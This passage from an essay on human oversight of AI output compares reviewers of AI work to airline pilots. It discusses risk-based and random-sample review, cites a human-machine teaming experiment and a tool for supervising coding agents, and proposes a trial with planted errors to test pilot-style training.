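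The best reply to the problem of volume is that overseers of AI could choose when to take an active role, as pilots do, and take one only for high-stakes work and a random sample of the rest. In the example of 600 items, the overseer could spend 15 minutes on each of the ten riskiest and use the remaining three and a half hours to write predictions for 42 others, chosen at random. The sample would show whether serious errors were occurring among the items nobody had considered risky. Pilots can choose more easily, because they know before takeoff roughly when the aircraft will turn, climb and descend.

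### The missing experiment

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained overseers of AI in an airline method and counted how many errors they caught. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey, describes the nearest one, an earlier experiment in which teams of three people and one AI agent flew missions with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. Some teams received training in communication and in responding to automation failures. They communicated better and showed better trust than teams that had learned only the basic skills, but they didn't perform better. The task was also close to aviation, so the result is weak evidence about reviewing text or code.

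Research on agents has mostly focused on the interface. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a system for supervising several coding agents at once, draws on studies of how people supervise machines. Its users found that it helped them coordinate and monitor the agents. Its developers say it is still unknown whether training people in management practices would make them better at supervising agents.

A trial could test the disputed point by giving the same reviewers some work with a known target, such as a change that should affect 1,200 customer records, and some without one, such as the report on the second shop. Researchers would train a random half of the reviewers to predict, compare and speak up, and plant errors in both kinds of work. If the training helped only with the customer records, the critics would be right that the pilots' method depends on a known target. If it helped about as much with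 the report, the lack of a target would matter less than they suppose.
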